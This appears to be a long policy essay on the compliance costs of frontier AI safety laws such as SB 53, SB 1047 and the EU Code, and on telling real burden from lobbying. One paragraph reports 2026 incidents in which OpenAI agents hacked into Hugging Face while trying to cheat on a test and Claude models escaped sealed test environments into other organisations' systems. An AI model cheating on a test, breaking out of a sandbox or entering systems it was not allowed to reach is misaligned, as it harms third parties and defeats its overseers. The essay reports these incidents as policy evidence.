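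*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared funding for young technology companies in the EU and the US. After the GDPR took effect, European companies had fewer funding rounds than American ones and raised less money, both in total and per round. Investors can react to a law before a company has spent anything on complying with it, so a count of staff hours would miss this effect.

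This finding only partly applies to frontier laws. The GDPR applied to ordinary startups as soon as they collected a customer's data, whereas a startup can grow for years before it reaches the thresholds in SB 53. Investors might still pay less for a company that hopes to become a frontier developer, but the expected cost of compliance would be distant and small compared with the company's spending on computing.

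*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to exit and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Some of the departing apps may have handled personal data in ways the law was meant to stop, so their exit was not necessarily a loss. The drop in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can know which of the missing apps would have become useful.

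There is little reason to expect a similar law to eliminate a third of frontier models. Many apps earn almost nothing, so even a modest legal bill can justify withdrawing them. A developer that has spent $100 million or more training a model won't abandon it to avoid writing a report. It might abandon or delay the model if a law exposed it to large liability, as SB 1047 would have done, but the app study provides little evidence of how likely that is.

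Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. European firms cut data storage by 26% and data processing by 15% relative to similar American firms. The economists calculate that firms would make cuts of this size if the GDPR had made data 20% more expensive on average.

That 20% is mostly a substantive cost, since the law was supposed to make companies more careful about the data they keep. It can't be applied to the cost of training a frontier model, because the state safety laws don't restrict training data or the amount of computing a developer may use. Researchers with access to developers' computing records could still use the method to check whether the amount of computing used for safety tests changed after a law took effect, instead of asking companies what the law had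 cost them.

The fourth study, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023), addresses the concern that regulation helps the largest companies. It tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside vendors they used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer vendors for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, including those owned by Google and Facebook, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

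Small vendors lost business under the GDPR because their customers became cautious, and exempting companies below a revenue threshold doesn't prevent that. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that the Illinois law will reshape vendor contracts and the checks that businesses make before buying AI. Some venture investors fear that buyers will demand audited safety frameworks even from exempt startups. If buyers do, small vendors could lose business under the state laws too. Researchers could look for this in purchasing records.

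Under the GDPR, websites could be fined for how their vendors handled data. The frontier laws put no such responsibility on a developer's customers, so those customers have less reason to drop small suppliers. The GDPR findings apply more directly to other parts of the EU AI Act, especially the high-risk rules, which will cover small companies as well as large ones and make some customers responsible for how they use the systems they buy.

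## Box-ticking as a criticism from both sides

Even an accurate estimate of compliance costs doesn't show whether the spending makes anyone safer. Opponents of AI safety laws and people who want stronger ones both complain that the laws encourage box-ticking, which means completing the required documents without reducing the risk the rule addresses. Opponents conclude that developers should have fewer duties, while those who want stronger laws favor duties that are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone.

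### The shared complaint

Suppose a law requires developers to assess whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and to publish the result. One developer asks its model 50 multiple-choice questions from a biology textbook, writes up the score and releases the model. Another pays specialists to spend a month trying to get dangerous help from its model, and adds safeguards wherever they succeed. Both can publish an assessment, but only the second developer has reduced the risk.

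Both sides also worry that paperwork takes time away from safety work. A company can hire more lawyers, but only the researcher who ran a test can easily explain what it found. If 50 safety researchers at a hypothetical company each spent two hours of a 40-hour week on forms, the company would lose the equivalent of 2.5 full-time researchers, or 5% of their time. No developer appears to have published a real figure.

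The accounting scholar Michael Power made a broader version of the complaint in his 1997 book *The Audit Society*. He argued that auditors often check an organisation's system of controls instead of the work itself, and that organisations then change to become easier to audit. If he is right, advocates can't prevent box-ticking just by requiring an audit, because a company can treat the audit as a paperwork exercise too.

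### Rinehart's case for fewer duties

Will Rinehart, who estimated how many hours complying with New York's RAISE bill would take, warned that the bill might put "compliance over actual safety outcomes". He argues that training a model to behave well mostly prevents accidents, such as bad advice, and does little against someone determined to build a bomb. He cites the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think people can easily misuse even a model that its developer has somehow made "safe". Leading companies therefore put content filters, human oversight and live monitoring around their models, and Rinehart believes this work is already ahead of the law.

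He is probably right that training alone won't stop a determined attacker. But the developer usually runs the filters and the monitoring, and outsiders still need to know whether they work. The bill required testing and risk mitigation, which could include filters. His argument would be stronger against a law that required developers to make the model itself harmless. It is also hard to apply to open models, which users can run without the filters.

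Companies could also stop paying for the filters. Alex Bores, who wrote the bill, said it was meant to ensure that no company had an economic incentive to cut corners or abandon its safety plan. Rinehart ended by asking for laws that favour effective risk mitigation over "regulatory theater", but he did not describe such a law.

### Anthropic's letters on SB 1047

Anthropic made a similar complaint in 2024 but wanted to keep a strong incentive for safety. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the California Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support SB 1047 only with major amendments. It argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, so a state agency that prescribed them might make companies spend time on useless ones. As an example, it said its leaders had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied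 it to a product launch.

Anthropic proposed that companies spending more than $100 million on a model publish a safety framework and decide for themselves what to put in it. Before any harm occurred, the state would mostly limit penalties to companies that failed to publish or follow their framework, or lied about it. If a poor framework materially contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability. Anthropic called this liability the core of its proposal.

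In a second letter, on August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that publication was not enough because companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. It suggested stronger liability, private regulators with an incentive to prevent catastrophes, or regulation through insurance. It also feared that if the state handled the bill's audits badly, auditors might not focus on core safety.

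These letters also served Anthropic's interests. In July the company asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents, because a short deadline would distract the people responding to them. It also wanted looser rules on test records and no new state agency. Trade groups could have made the same requests. Unlike most of them, Anthropic accepted liability in return, but its proposal would have barred the state from suing over inadequate testing until a catastrophe was imminent or had happened.

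SB 53 later gave Anthropic most of this relief without the liability. Anthropic endorsed the bill, although it had considered the part that California enacted insufficient on its own.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei, the company's chief executive, defends that choice. He argues that disclosure was the right first step because laws passed before the risks were clear might have created "pointless or low-value compliance requirements". This is difficult to reconcile with the August letter, which listed harder incentives as essential. He now wants qualified outsiders to test the most capable models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, the government could block a release if the results were unacceptable.

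### A shorter list of documents

In *On the EU AI Code of Practice*, their November 2024 comment on the Code's first draft, Miles Brundage and Dean Ball supported disclosures with a foreseeable benefit and opposed "transparency for its own sake". They gave the example of a request for details of training data, which a company might answer in a few paragraphs or in hundreds of pages. To cut documents without giving up on disclosure, they told the drafters to decide first what the government, the AI community or the public would gain from the answer.

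They also thought the draft's list of risks was so broad that companies and regulators would spread their attention too thinly. A company can test before release whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but it can't measure the model's negative effects on "society as a whole". They proposed keeping five risks that companies could test for in advance and adding only extreme ones, such as harms equivalent to more than $10 billion in damage.

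On some points they wanted more disclosure than the draft required. They asked companies to publish their safety frameworks, their security standards and the goals they give their models. They also wanted detailed protection for whistleblowers, and they wanted the AI Office to publish how often it allowed companies to redact information and why.

One of their proposed cuts would have made checking harder. To avoid duplication, they wanted companies to update their frameworks periodically instead of writing separate safety reports. But a framework sets out only general policy, so an auditor needs the report on a particular model to see how the company applied that policy and whether the model passed its tests. The final Code requires both documents, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) explains.

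### One safety framework, two remedies

A developer might publish a framework that promises to test every model for help with biological weapons and to add "appropriate" safeguards if the risk is "significant". The developer could keep this promise by choosing an easy test and reading "significant" narrowly. An opponent of oversight would say the document is useless and the law should stop requiring it. An advocate of oversight would say someone other than the developer should choose the test.

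Dropping the framework saves only the cost of writing it. If that takes 400 hours at $120 an hour, the developer saves $48,000. Outside testing costs several times as much. The Future Society estimates about €410,000 for the largest model, excluding fixes and delays.

| Remedy | How a developer could still comply without reducing risk | Main effect on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the framework | It has nothing to comply with | Less paperwork |
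| Require outside testing | Choose a lenient tester or restrict its access | More testing, and delay if the tests find a danger |
| Set a maximum level of risk | Estimate the risk with favourable assumptions | Possibly expensive safeguards or a cancelled release |
| Make the developer liable for catastrophes | Gamble that none will happen | More spending on safety, insurance and legal advice |

In a commentary for AI Frontiers, Henry Papadatos gives the US limit on aviation risk as less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours, or about one per 114,000 years of continuous flight. He wants regulators to work towards similar limits for AI but accepts that they are hard to define now. Aviation regulators can count accidents over a huge number of flights, whereas an AI developer would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, which leaves plenty of room for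 convenient assumptions.

Liability doesn't require prescribing anything, but it works badly for the largest disasters. Suppose a developer sees a 1% chance that its model will contribute to a $10 billion disaster, and expects a court to make it pay in half of such cases. Its expected liability is $50 million, so it has reason to spend up to that much on prevention. If the developer has only $2 billion, it can't lose more than that, and its expected liability falls to $10 million. Compulsory insurance would restore some of the incentive, but the developer would have to pay the premiums.

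Advocates therefore shouldn't present their remedies as a way to make compliance cheaper. Some of the paperwork may disappear, but the cost of substantive compliance will usually rise because developers will have to do more safety work.

### Do documents change what developers do?

The evidence is thin and comes mostly from companies and their critics. By July 2024, Anthropic had applied its safety policy to two major launches and considered it effective and "a reasonable burden" for companies that could afford to train such models. Anthropic was judging itself, but its account is more credible because it admitted that the first launch exposed ambiguities in the policy.

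A mandatory list can also make companies address risks that they have ignored. According to AI Frontiers, when the EU Code appeared in July 2025, no company's framework comprehensively covered all four risks that the Code names by default. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control. Companies that signed the Code, including Anthropic, have to assess all four. Someone would have to compare the tests that companies ran before and after to find out whether this requirement changed more than their documents.

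Another criticism is that legal requirements produced a weaker document. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi relays safety advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its voluntary policy. Calvin says the framework is weaker than the policy and has no binding provisions on the company's internal use of its models. SB 53 would give any company a reason to write a separate, weaker framework, because the state can penalize a developer for breaking a promise in its legal framework but not for leaving the promise out.

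Amodei answered Calvin with a list of costly decisions Anthropic had made, including delaying the Mythos model and filtering biology questions aggressively. If Anthropic does more than its legal framework requires, it isn't merely ticking boxes. But then outsiders can learn little from the framework about what the company does, and they can't credit the law for the additional measures.

The incidents of 2026 show that a published framework doesn't prevent serious failures, since OpenAI and Anthropic both had one. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and how Claude models left supposedly sealed test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Amodei wrote in September that similar but less severe incidents had happened across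 the industry.

Nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without the frameworks, so the incidents don't show that the frameworks were useless. There is also no evidence that paperwork distracted the staff involved. The failures happened during the companies' own tests, not while customers were using the models. AI Frontiers points out that the EU Code doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, and Calvin complains of the same gap in Anthropic's legal framework. The incidents are at least as good a reason to extend the rules to internal use as to drop documents.

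Military aviation offers a clearer example of box-ticking. Some AI safety researchers want developers to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's Royal Air Force had one for its Nimrod aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe, treated the work as a paper exercise and missed the danger. He recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and concentrating them on the main risks.

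### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September 2026 to admitting "embedded evaluators", outsiders with much the same access as employees. They would report incidents, examine how the company trains its models and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes his admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" in Anthropic's published reports, even though they run to hundreds of pages. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Sam Altman also promised evaluators with employee-level access at OpenAI.

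Anthropic has since given six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings without approval, apart from limited redactions of details such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, for example, a nonprofit that does narrower reviews of biological risk, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

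OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but considers the terms weaker than what Altman promised. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which makes this restriction less harmful.

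Embedded evaluators are harder to satisfy with a polished report, because they can compare it with what the staff are doing. But Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and will see only a sample of its work. Independence is another problem. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

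The six METR employees would cost $2.4 million a year at $400,000 each, the salary assumed earlier for Brundage's three additional employees. That is twice his estimate for complying with the Code's systemic-risk provisions. Nonprofit evaluators may bring their own funding, in which case donors bear much of the cost.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on a more conventional audit. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Power's criticism applies here, because a company can set low goals for its controls and pass by meeting them. The accord names no common auditor or testing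 method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together.

State legislators face the same difficulty. According to Keith, Doug Fiefia said in December 2026 that Utah's lawmakers were considering mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. At the same event, CCIA's president suggested international standards. Such standards would make audits easier to compare, but if they mainly describe documents, companies could meet them by writing better documents.

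Amodei has since gone further than audits or disclosure. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast companies may improve their models. Developers would find it hard to comply with such limits only on paper if evaluators could watch the training, and the limits could cost them far more than any report.

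### Why the alternatives still need records

Every alternative that advocates propose depends on some of the paperwork that opponents want to cut. METR proposes investigating incidents by reading transcripts of what the models did, interviewing employees and studying how the company trained the models. Evaluators with employee-level access can read internal records directly, so the company may have less to write for outsiders, but it still has to keep the records.

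Liability also depends on old documents. If someone uses a model in an attack three years after its release, a court can't judge whether a poor framework contributed unless it can read the version that applied at the time. Anthropic asked legislators to remove much of SB 1047's paperwork, but it also proposed that developers keep a copy of their safety framework for five years, the same period that Rinehart questioned for test records.

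## How to tell evidence of burden from strategic lobbying

A legislator who wants to know what a safety rule will cost usually has to ask the companies that would pay for it. Bernhagen and Bräuninger point out in *Structural Power and Public Policy* that firms collect cost data in ordinary business. They quote a lobbyist who was surprised at how often civil servants called him for information he assumed they had. But a company gains if lawmakers drop the rule, whether the cost would be large or small, so the legislator may hear the same complaint in both cases.

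Supporters of a rule have an incentive to understate its costs, and they usually know less about them. *Support for SB 1047*, a page of endorsements, quotes the AI company Imbue as "proof that all frontier model developers can implement robust safety practices" and stay competitive. But Imbue also said it might develop covered models in the future, so it had not yet had to comply with anything like the bill's duties. One company's experience also can't prove that all the others could do the same.

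A self-interested claim can still be true.

### When talk is believable

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, nobody can verify it, and it doesn't bind the speaker. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant who knows her ability when the employer does not. If she would be miserable in a job that didn't suit her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the better-paid job whether or not it suits her, the employer learns nothing from her claim to high ability. If she wants to seem only a little more able than she is, the employer can believe a rough statement but not a precise one.

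The same company can be believable on one question and not on another. A developer has little reason to lie when a regulator asks which of two equally informative reporting formats is cheaper, but an obvious reason to exaggerate when asked whether it should have to report at all. A concession is also stronger evidence than a complaint. CEPS was defending its own cost study when it agreed that quality management is a serious expense for small firms, and it had no motive to say so unless it was true.

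Lobbying can also be informative because it costs money. *Lobbying and asymmetric information* (Potters and van Winden, 1992) argues that when a group's and a policymaker's interests partly conflict, lobbying can inform the policymaker only if it is costly and the group's preferences point in the right direction. Suppose a rule would cost a company either $10 million or $1 million, and only the company knows which. If a campaign costs $2 million and always succeeds, only a company facing the $10 million cost will pay for one. If a campaign costs $200,000, the company will run one in either case, and legislators learn nothing from it.

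A company that exaggerates also risks its reputation, but Bernhagen and Bräuninger assume in their main model that policymakers discover the exaggeration only after they pass the rule. When lobbying kills a rule, nobody finds out what it would have cost. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so nobody will measure what complying with it would have cost, and neither side has to answer for its predictions.

Bernhagen and Bräuninger compare two campaigns. In Britain, the four largest banks claimed in 2002 that a proposed rule on small business accounts could harm small businesses. The Competition Commission had already calculated that the banks' returns on this business were at least seven percentage points above their 15% cost of capital, which contradicted the claim. The rule would cost each bank over $100 million a year, but an HSBC manager estimated that his bank had spent less than $20,000 on lobbying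 over 18 months, and the banks soon gave in.

An expensive campaign against a rule shows that a company cares about the outcome, but the reason may have little to do with the rule's own cost. The government of the German state of Hesse planned to stop using PVC plastic in social housing, which would have raised the cost of each home by about 2%. In 1993 the industry predicted up to 10,000 job losses and brought 6,000 workers to a demonstration, and the government backed down. The companies had little to lose from this rule but feared that other German states would copy it. An AI developer might likewise spend heavily to stop one state's bill because it expects twenty other states to copy it.

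Bernhagen and Bräuninger chose these cases to fit particular conditions in their model, so the cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it. Such models also assume that the lobbyist knows the truth. In *Information, Access, and Contributions*, groups that share the public's interests report honestly and get access to the policymaker without paying. But a safety organisation may share those interests and still not know what an evaluation costs.

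### Rules that hurt rivals more

Large companies sometimes want a costly rule. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* treats that sentence as the heart of his theory, while a mostly admiring essay in ProMarket says this claim is too strong. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a milder version from the economist Sam Peltzman, who thinks a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms, as when drug companies must prove that a new medicine works.

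Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explain how a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. The rule has to raise the market price by more than it raises the company's average cost. Suppose a large developer sells 10 million subscriptions a year, and a rule adds $1 to its cost per subscription and $6 to its smaller rivals'. If the rivals' higher costs raise the market price by $3, the large developer earns an extra $2 per subscription, or $20 million a year if its sales don't fall when the price rises.

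There is some evidence that companies behave this way. Macedoni and Weinberger used machine learning to classify more than 20,000 US lobbying reports by whether the company supported or opposed stricter regulation. Companies at the 75th percentile of sales were 12 percentage points more likely to support it than those at the 25th. The link was strongest in industries where most compliance costs are fixed. Among companies of similar size, those with more physical capital tended to oppose regulation.

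It is hard to say what this predicts for frontier developers, which are large but also own or rent enormous amounts of hardware. Macedoni and Weinberger attribute the opposition to new rules that can force a factory to rebuild its equipment, but safety testing doesn't make a developer replace its chips. The state laws also exempt small rivals from most duties, which removes much of the advantage a large developer could hope for. A large developer could still gain an advantage over another with weaker safety practices, which gives it a reason to understate what a rule costs others.

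### Questions about the claim

A useful complaint names a specific duty, so that outsiders can look it up and estimate its cost. Zvi broke SB 1047 down into separate duties, such as reporting each new deployment to the attorney general within 30 days, and opponents could have estimated the hours each would take. The duty must also be in the current text. In October 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* listed differences between the California and New York laws, but lawmakers removed most of them five months later. A critic who still cites the removed differences describes a burden that no longer exists. This test can be unfair to small firms, which may know that a bill worries their lawyer but not which clause is responsible.

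The kind of cost also matters. If "red tape" means outside evaluation, the speaker is asking for less safety work, and simpler forms won't address the complaint. But companies classify their own costs and can leave things out. *Informational lobbying* (Herlem and Swank, 2012) argues that a complex issue gives an interest group more opportunities to manipulate a decision-maker, and that the group may reveal only part of what it knows. A developer could truthfully report its hours of paperwork without mentioning how many go into a system card it would publish anyway.

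A claim of burden should count only the costs that a law adds. Companies overstate these costs when they include work they already do, but supporters of a law are also wrong to assume that existing practice makes compliance free. The law firm ZwillGen warns that developers may have to update their published protocols and model cards to match the detail that SB 53 requires, and that large developers must combine their policies in a single framework. They also need to check their wording more carefully, because a misleading statement can now lead to civil liability. Any estimate of added cost depends on how accurately it guesses what a company would have done without the law.

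The people said to bear the burden of a law should be the people its text covers. Lobbyists have a reason to speak for small businesses, which attract more sympathy than large ones. *Innovation or irrelevance*, a report by SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinationals, describes a letter that the Connected Commerce Council sent to members of the European Parliament on behalf of small businesses during negotiations over an EU competition law. When journalists contacted the signatories, most didn't remember signing. Google funded the council's EU work, and the council says it discloses this funding.

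The funding behind a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't prove it wrong. ITIF, whose Center for Data Innovation produced the €31 billion estimate for the AI Act, told SOMO that it was being attacked for its donors instead of its analysis. That complaint is fair, and the estimate failed because of its arithmetic.

Reading a bill's text also won't reveal its indirect costs. *SB 53 FAQs*, a defence of an earlier version of the California bill, claims that small open-source developers "aren't affected at all". That version may have placed no direct duties on them, but their customers might still have made demands because of it.

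### Questions about the speaker

A speaker's proposed remedy should fit the burden they describe. If there are too few auditors, lawmakers can delay audits until there are more. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did this in its version of SB 53, which postponed annual audits until 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. California's legislators eventually removed the audits entirely, and anyone who cited the shortage to support removal needed a further argument. The test can mislead when speakers bargain by asking for more than they expect to get. A German executive told Bernhagen and Bräuninger that his industry doesn't really do this, because nobody would believe it the next time, but he had an obvious reason to say so.

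Amendments provide another test. If lawmakers remove a duty and the objection to it doesn't change, the speaker probably objects to something else. Transformer reported in 2024 that a legislative analysis of SB 1047 listed Google as opposed unless amended, Meta as having concerns and IBM as fully opposed. Google's position is the most useful if it comes with a list of amendments, because others can later check whether Google dropped its opposition once they were made. An unchanged objection can still be reasonable if the amendment was too small. An objection can also fade for reasons unrelated to cost, as when the British banks decided they were going to lose.

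Finally, a company should describe the cost in the same way to investors, courts and other governments. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) gives the example of a firm that wants a high bond rating and low wage demands. The firm is tempted to exaggerate its profits to the rating agency and understate them to the union, so neither should believe what it says in private. If it has to tell both the same thing in public, the two temptations can cancel out. An AI developer is in a similar position if it wants legislators to think a rule is expensive and investors to think it is not. The laboratory experiment in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* found that adding a second audience changed what people communicated roughly as the theory predicts.

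A second audience can also make a speaker less honest. A developer might tell a regulator in confidence how long its safety tests take but refuse to disclose this in a hearing that its competitors can watch. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion.

A company's differing statements about a compliance cost may both be true. A $5 million cost is too small to matter to the shareholders of a company with $10 billion in revenue, but it is still a waste if the work achieves nothing. Consistent statements are weak evidence when both audiences can give the company what it wants. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that confidential papers Google and Microsoft sent to EU governments repeated Meta's public complaint that the Code went beyond the AI Act, but all three companies were asking for lighter rules.

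Differences between a group's statements can be hard to interpret. CCIA's European branch called the EU Code too prescriptive about external evaluations, and a year later CCIA's president asked American lawmakers to define what an AI audit measures. The group may have changed its mind, or it may want a clear definition with few instructions about how to meet it.

### Five claims compared

The table applies six of the seven tests. It leaves out consistency between audiences, because most of these speakers are trade groups, investment firms or nonprofits that don't report compliance costs to shareholders.

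| | European businesses on late standards | Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz on SB 1047 | CCIA on preemption | CCIA Europe on the final EU Code | The Future Society on EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The high-risk rules cost more without standards | Startups would bear much of the burden | Preemption would save $600 billion | The Code is a "disproportionate burden" | Compliance costs are negligible |
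| Names a duty? | Yes | Yes, but sometimes misreads it | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Identifies the kind of cost? | Yes, legal uncertainty | Rarely | No | Rarely | Yes, but omits fixes and delay |
| Incremental? | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Mostly |
| Right payer? | Yes | No, for direct duties | Not shown | Yes | Yes |
| Remedy fits? | Yes, if the delay ends | Partly | Not shown | Partly | No |
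| Responds to amendment? | Too early to tell | Partly | Not tested | Slightly | Not tested |
| Verdict | Good evidence of a burden, poor evidence of its size | Weak on direct costs, plausible on access to open models | No evidence of compliance costs | Unproven | Sound on testing, too confident overall |

The complaint about late standards is good evidence of burden because companies could not have solved the problem themselves and a temporary delay addresses it. If the same companies ask for another delay in 2027, after the standards have arrived, their complaint should no longer count as good evidence.

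The bill's thresholds refute the investors' claim about direct costs, but not their concern about open models, which would apply even if startups had no duties under the bill.

CCIA's $600 billion total would have been the same if complying with state laws cost each company $1,000 or $1 million.

CCIA Europe named one expensive duty, external evaluation, but never showed that following the Code costs more than meeting the AI Act's requirements another way.

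The Future Society's conclusion holds for the cost of testing and documentation, but not for the cost of making a model safe enough to pass, which the organization left out. A trade group that overstated the burden by leaving something out would deserve the same criticism.

### What regulators can demand

Regulators can get better evidence by asking for claims that someone can verify. Lyon and Maxwell, in *Astroturf*, distinguish models of cheap talk from models in which a lobbyist provides "hard" information that others can check. A company's statement that its staff spent 340 hours on a particular report last year is hard information if someone can look at the timesheets, while a general statement that a bill is burdensome is not.

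The easiest improvement is an itemised form. For each duty, the company would list the hours, the wage, any outside fees, what it did before the rule, and whether the cost is for paperwork, legal uncertainty or a change in practice. Separate entries would make it harder for a company to disclose only the convenient facts, the problem Herlem and Swank describe. Regulators should ask supporters of the rule who submit cost estimates to fill in the same form, writing "unknown" where they don't know.

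The effort of filling in the form could itself discourage weak claims. Rasmusen (1993) summarises a model by Ainsworth in which the government sets the cost of lobbying and should make it high enough that false claims are unprofitable. But the same cost also deters honest firms with few staff. Forty hours of work at $120 an hour comes to $4,800, which is negligible for a frontier developer but not for a ten-person startup. Regulators could instead interview small firms and fill in the form for them.

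Companies can still invent itemised figures, so someone has to check some of them. If auditors check one figure in five and always recognise an inflated one, the penalty must exceed $5 million to deter a company that would gain $1 million from inflating a figure. Legislatures are unlikely to impose a penalty that large for a lobbying claim. Since there are only a handful of frontier developers, it would be simpler to visit all of them and check a random selection of duties and weeks against timesheets and invoices. The Illinois auditors will have access to company records from 2028 and could collect cost data at the same time, although the companies will be paying them.

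Developers will object that cost data reveal how they test their models. Averages give little protection when only five or six companies report, because each can subtract its own figure from the total and estimate the others. The regulator could publish ranges and keep the exact figures confidential, as long as an independent researcher can examine the exact figures.

When lawmakers pass a rule, they should also schedule a review, perhaps for three years after it takes effect, and publish both sides' forecasts alongside the result. Both sides would then have a reputation to protect when they make forecasts, at least if the rule passes. If it doesn't pass, researchers could look for a similar duty elsewhere. For example, developers that opposed the testing requirements in SB 1047 now test their models under the EU Code, and their costs there would provide a rough check on their claims in California.

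A review needs a baseline record of what companies spend before the rule applies. It is too late for California to collect one for SB 53, but Illinois has until 2028 to do so for the audit. The review must also establish whether companies complied, since a company that ignores a rule spends nothing on complying with it. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group wants stricter rules, but anyone who wants a reliable cost figure for SB 53 has the same problem.

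If a review could lead lawmakers to relax a rule because of its cost, a company has reason to charge as much staff time as possible to compliance in the years before the review. The agency that enforces the rule has reason to protect it by accepting low figures too easily. Lawmakers should therefore assign the review to a body that neither pays for compliance nor enforces the rule, such as a state auditor, and ask it to measure what the spending achieved too.
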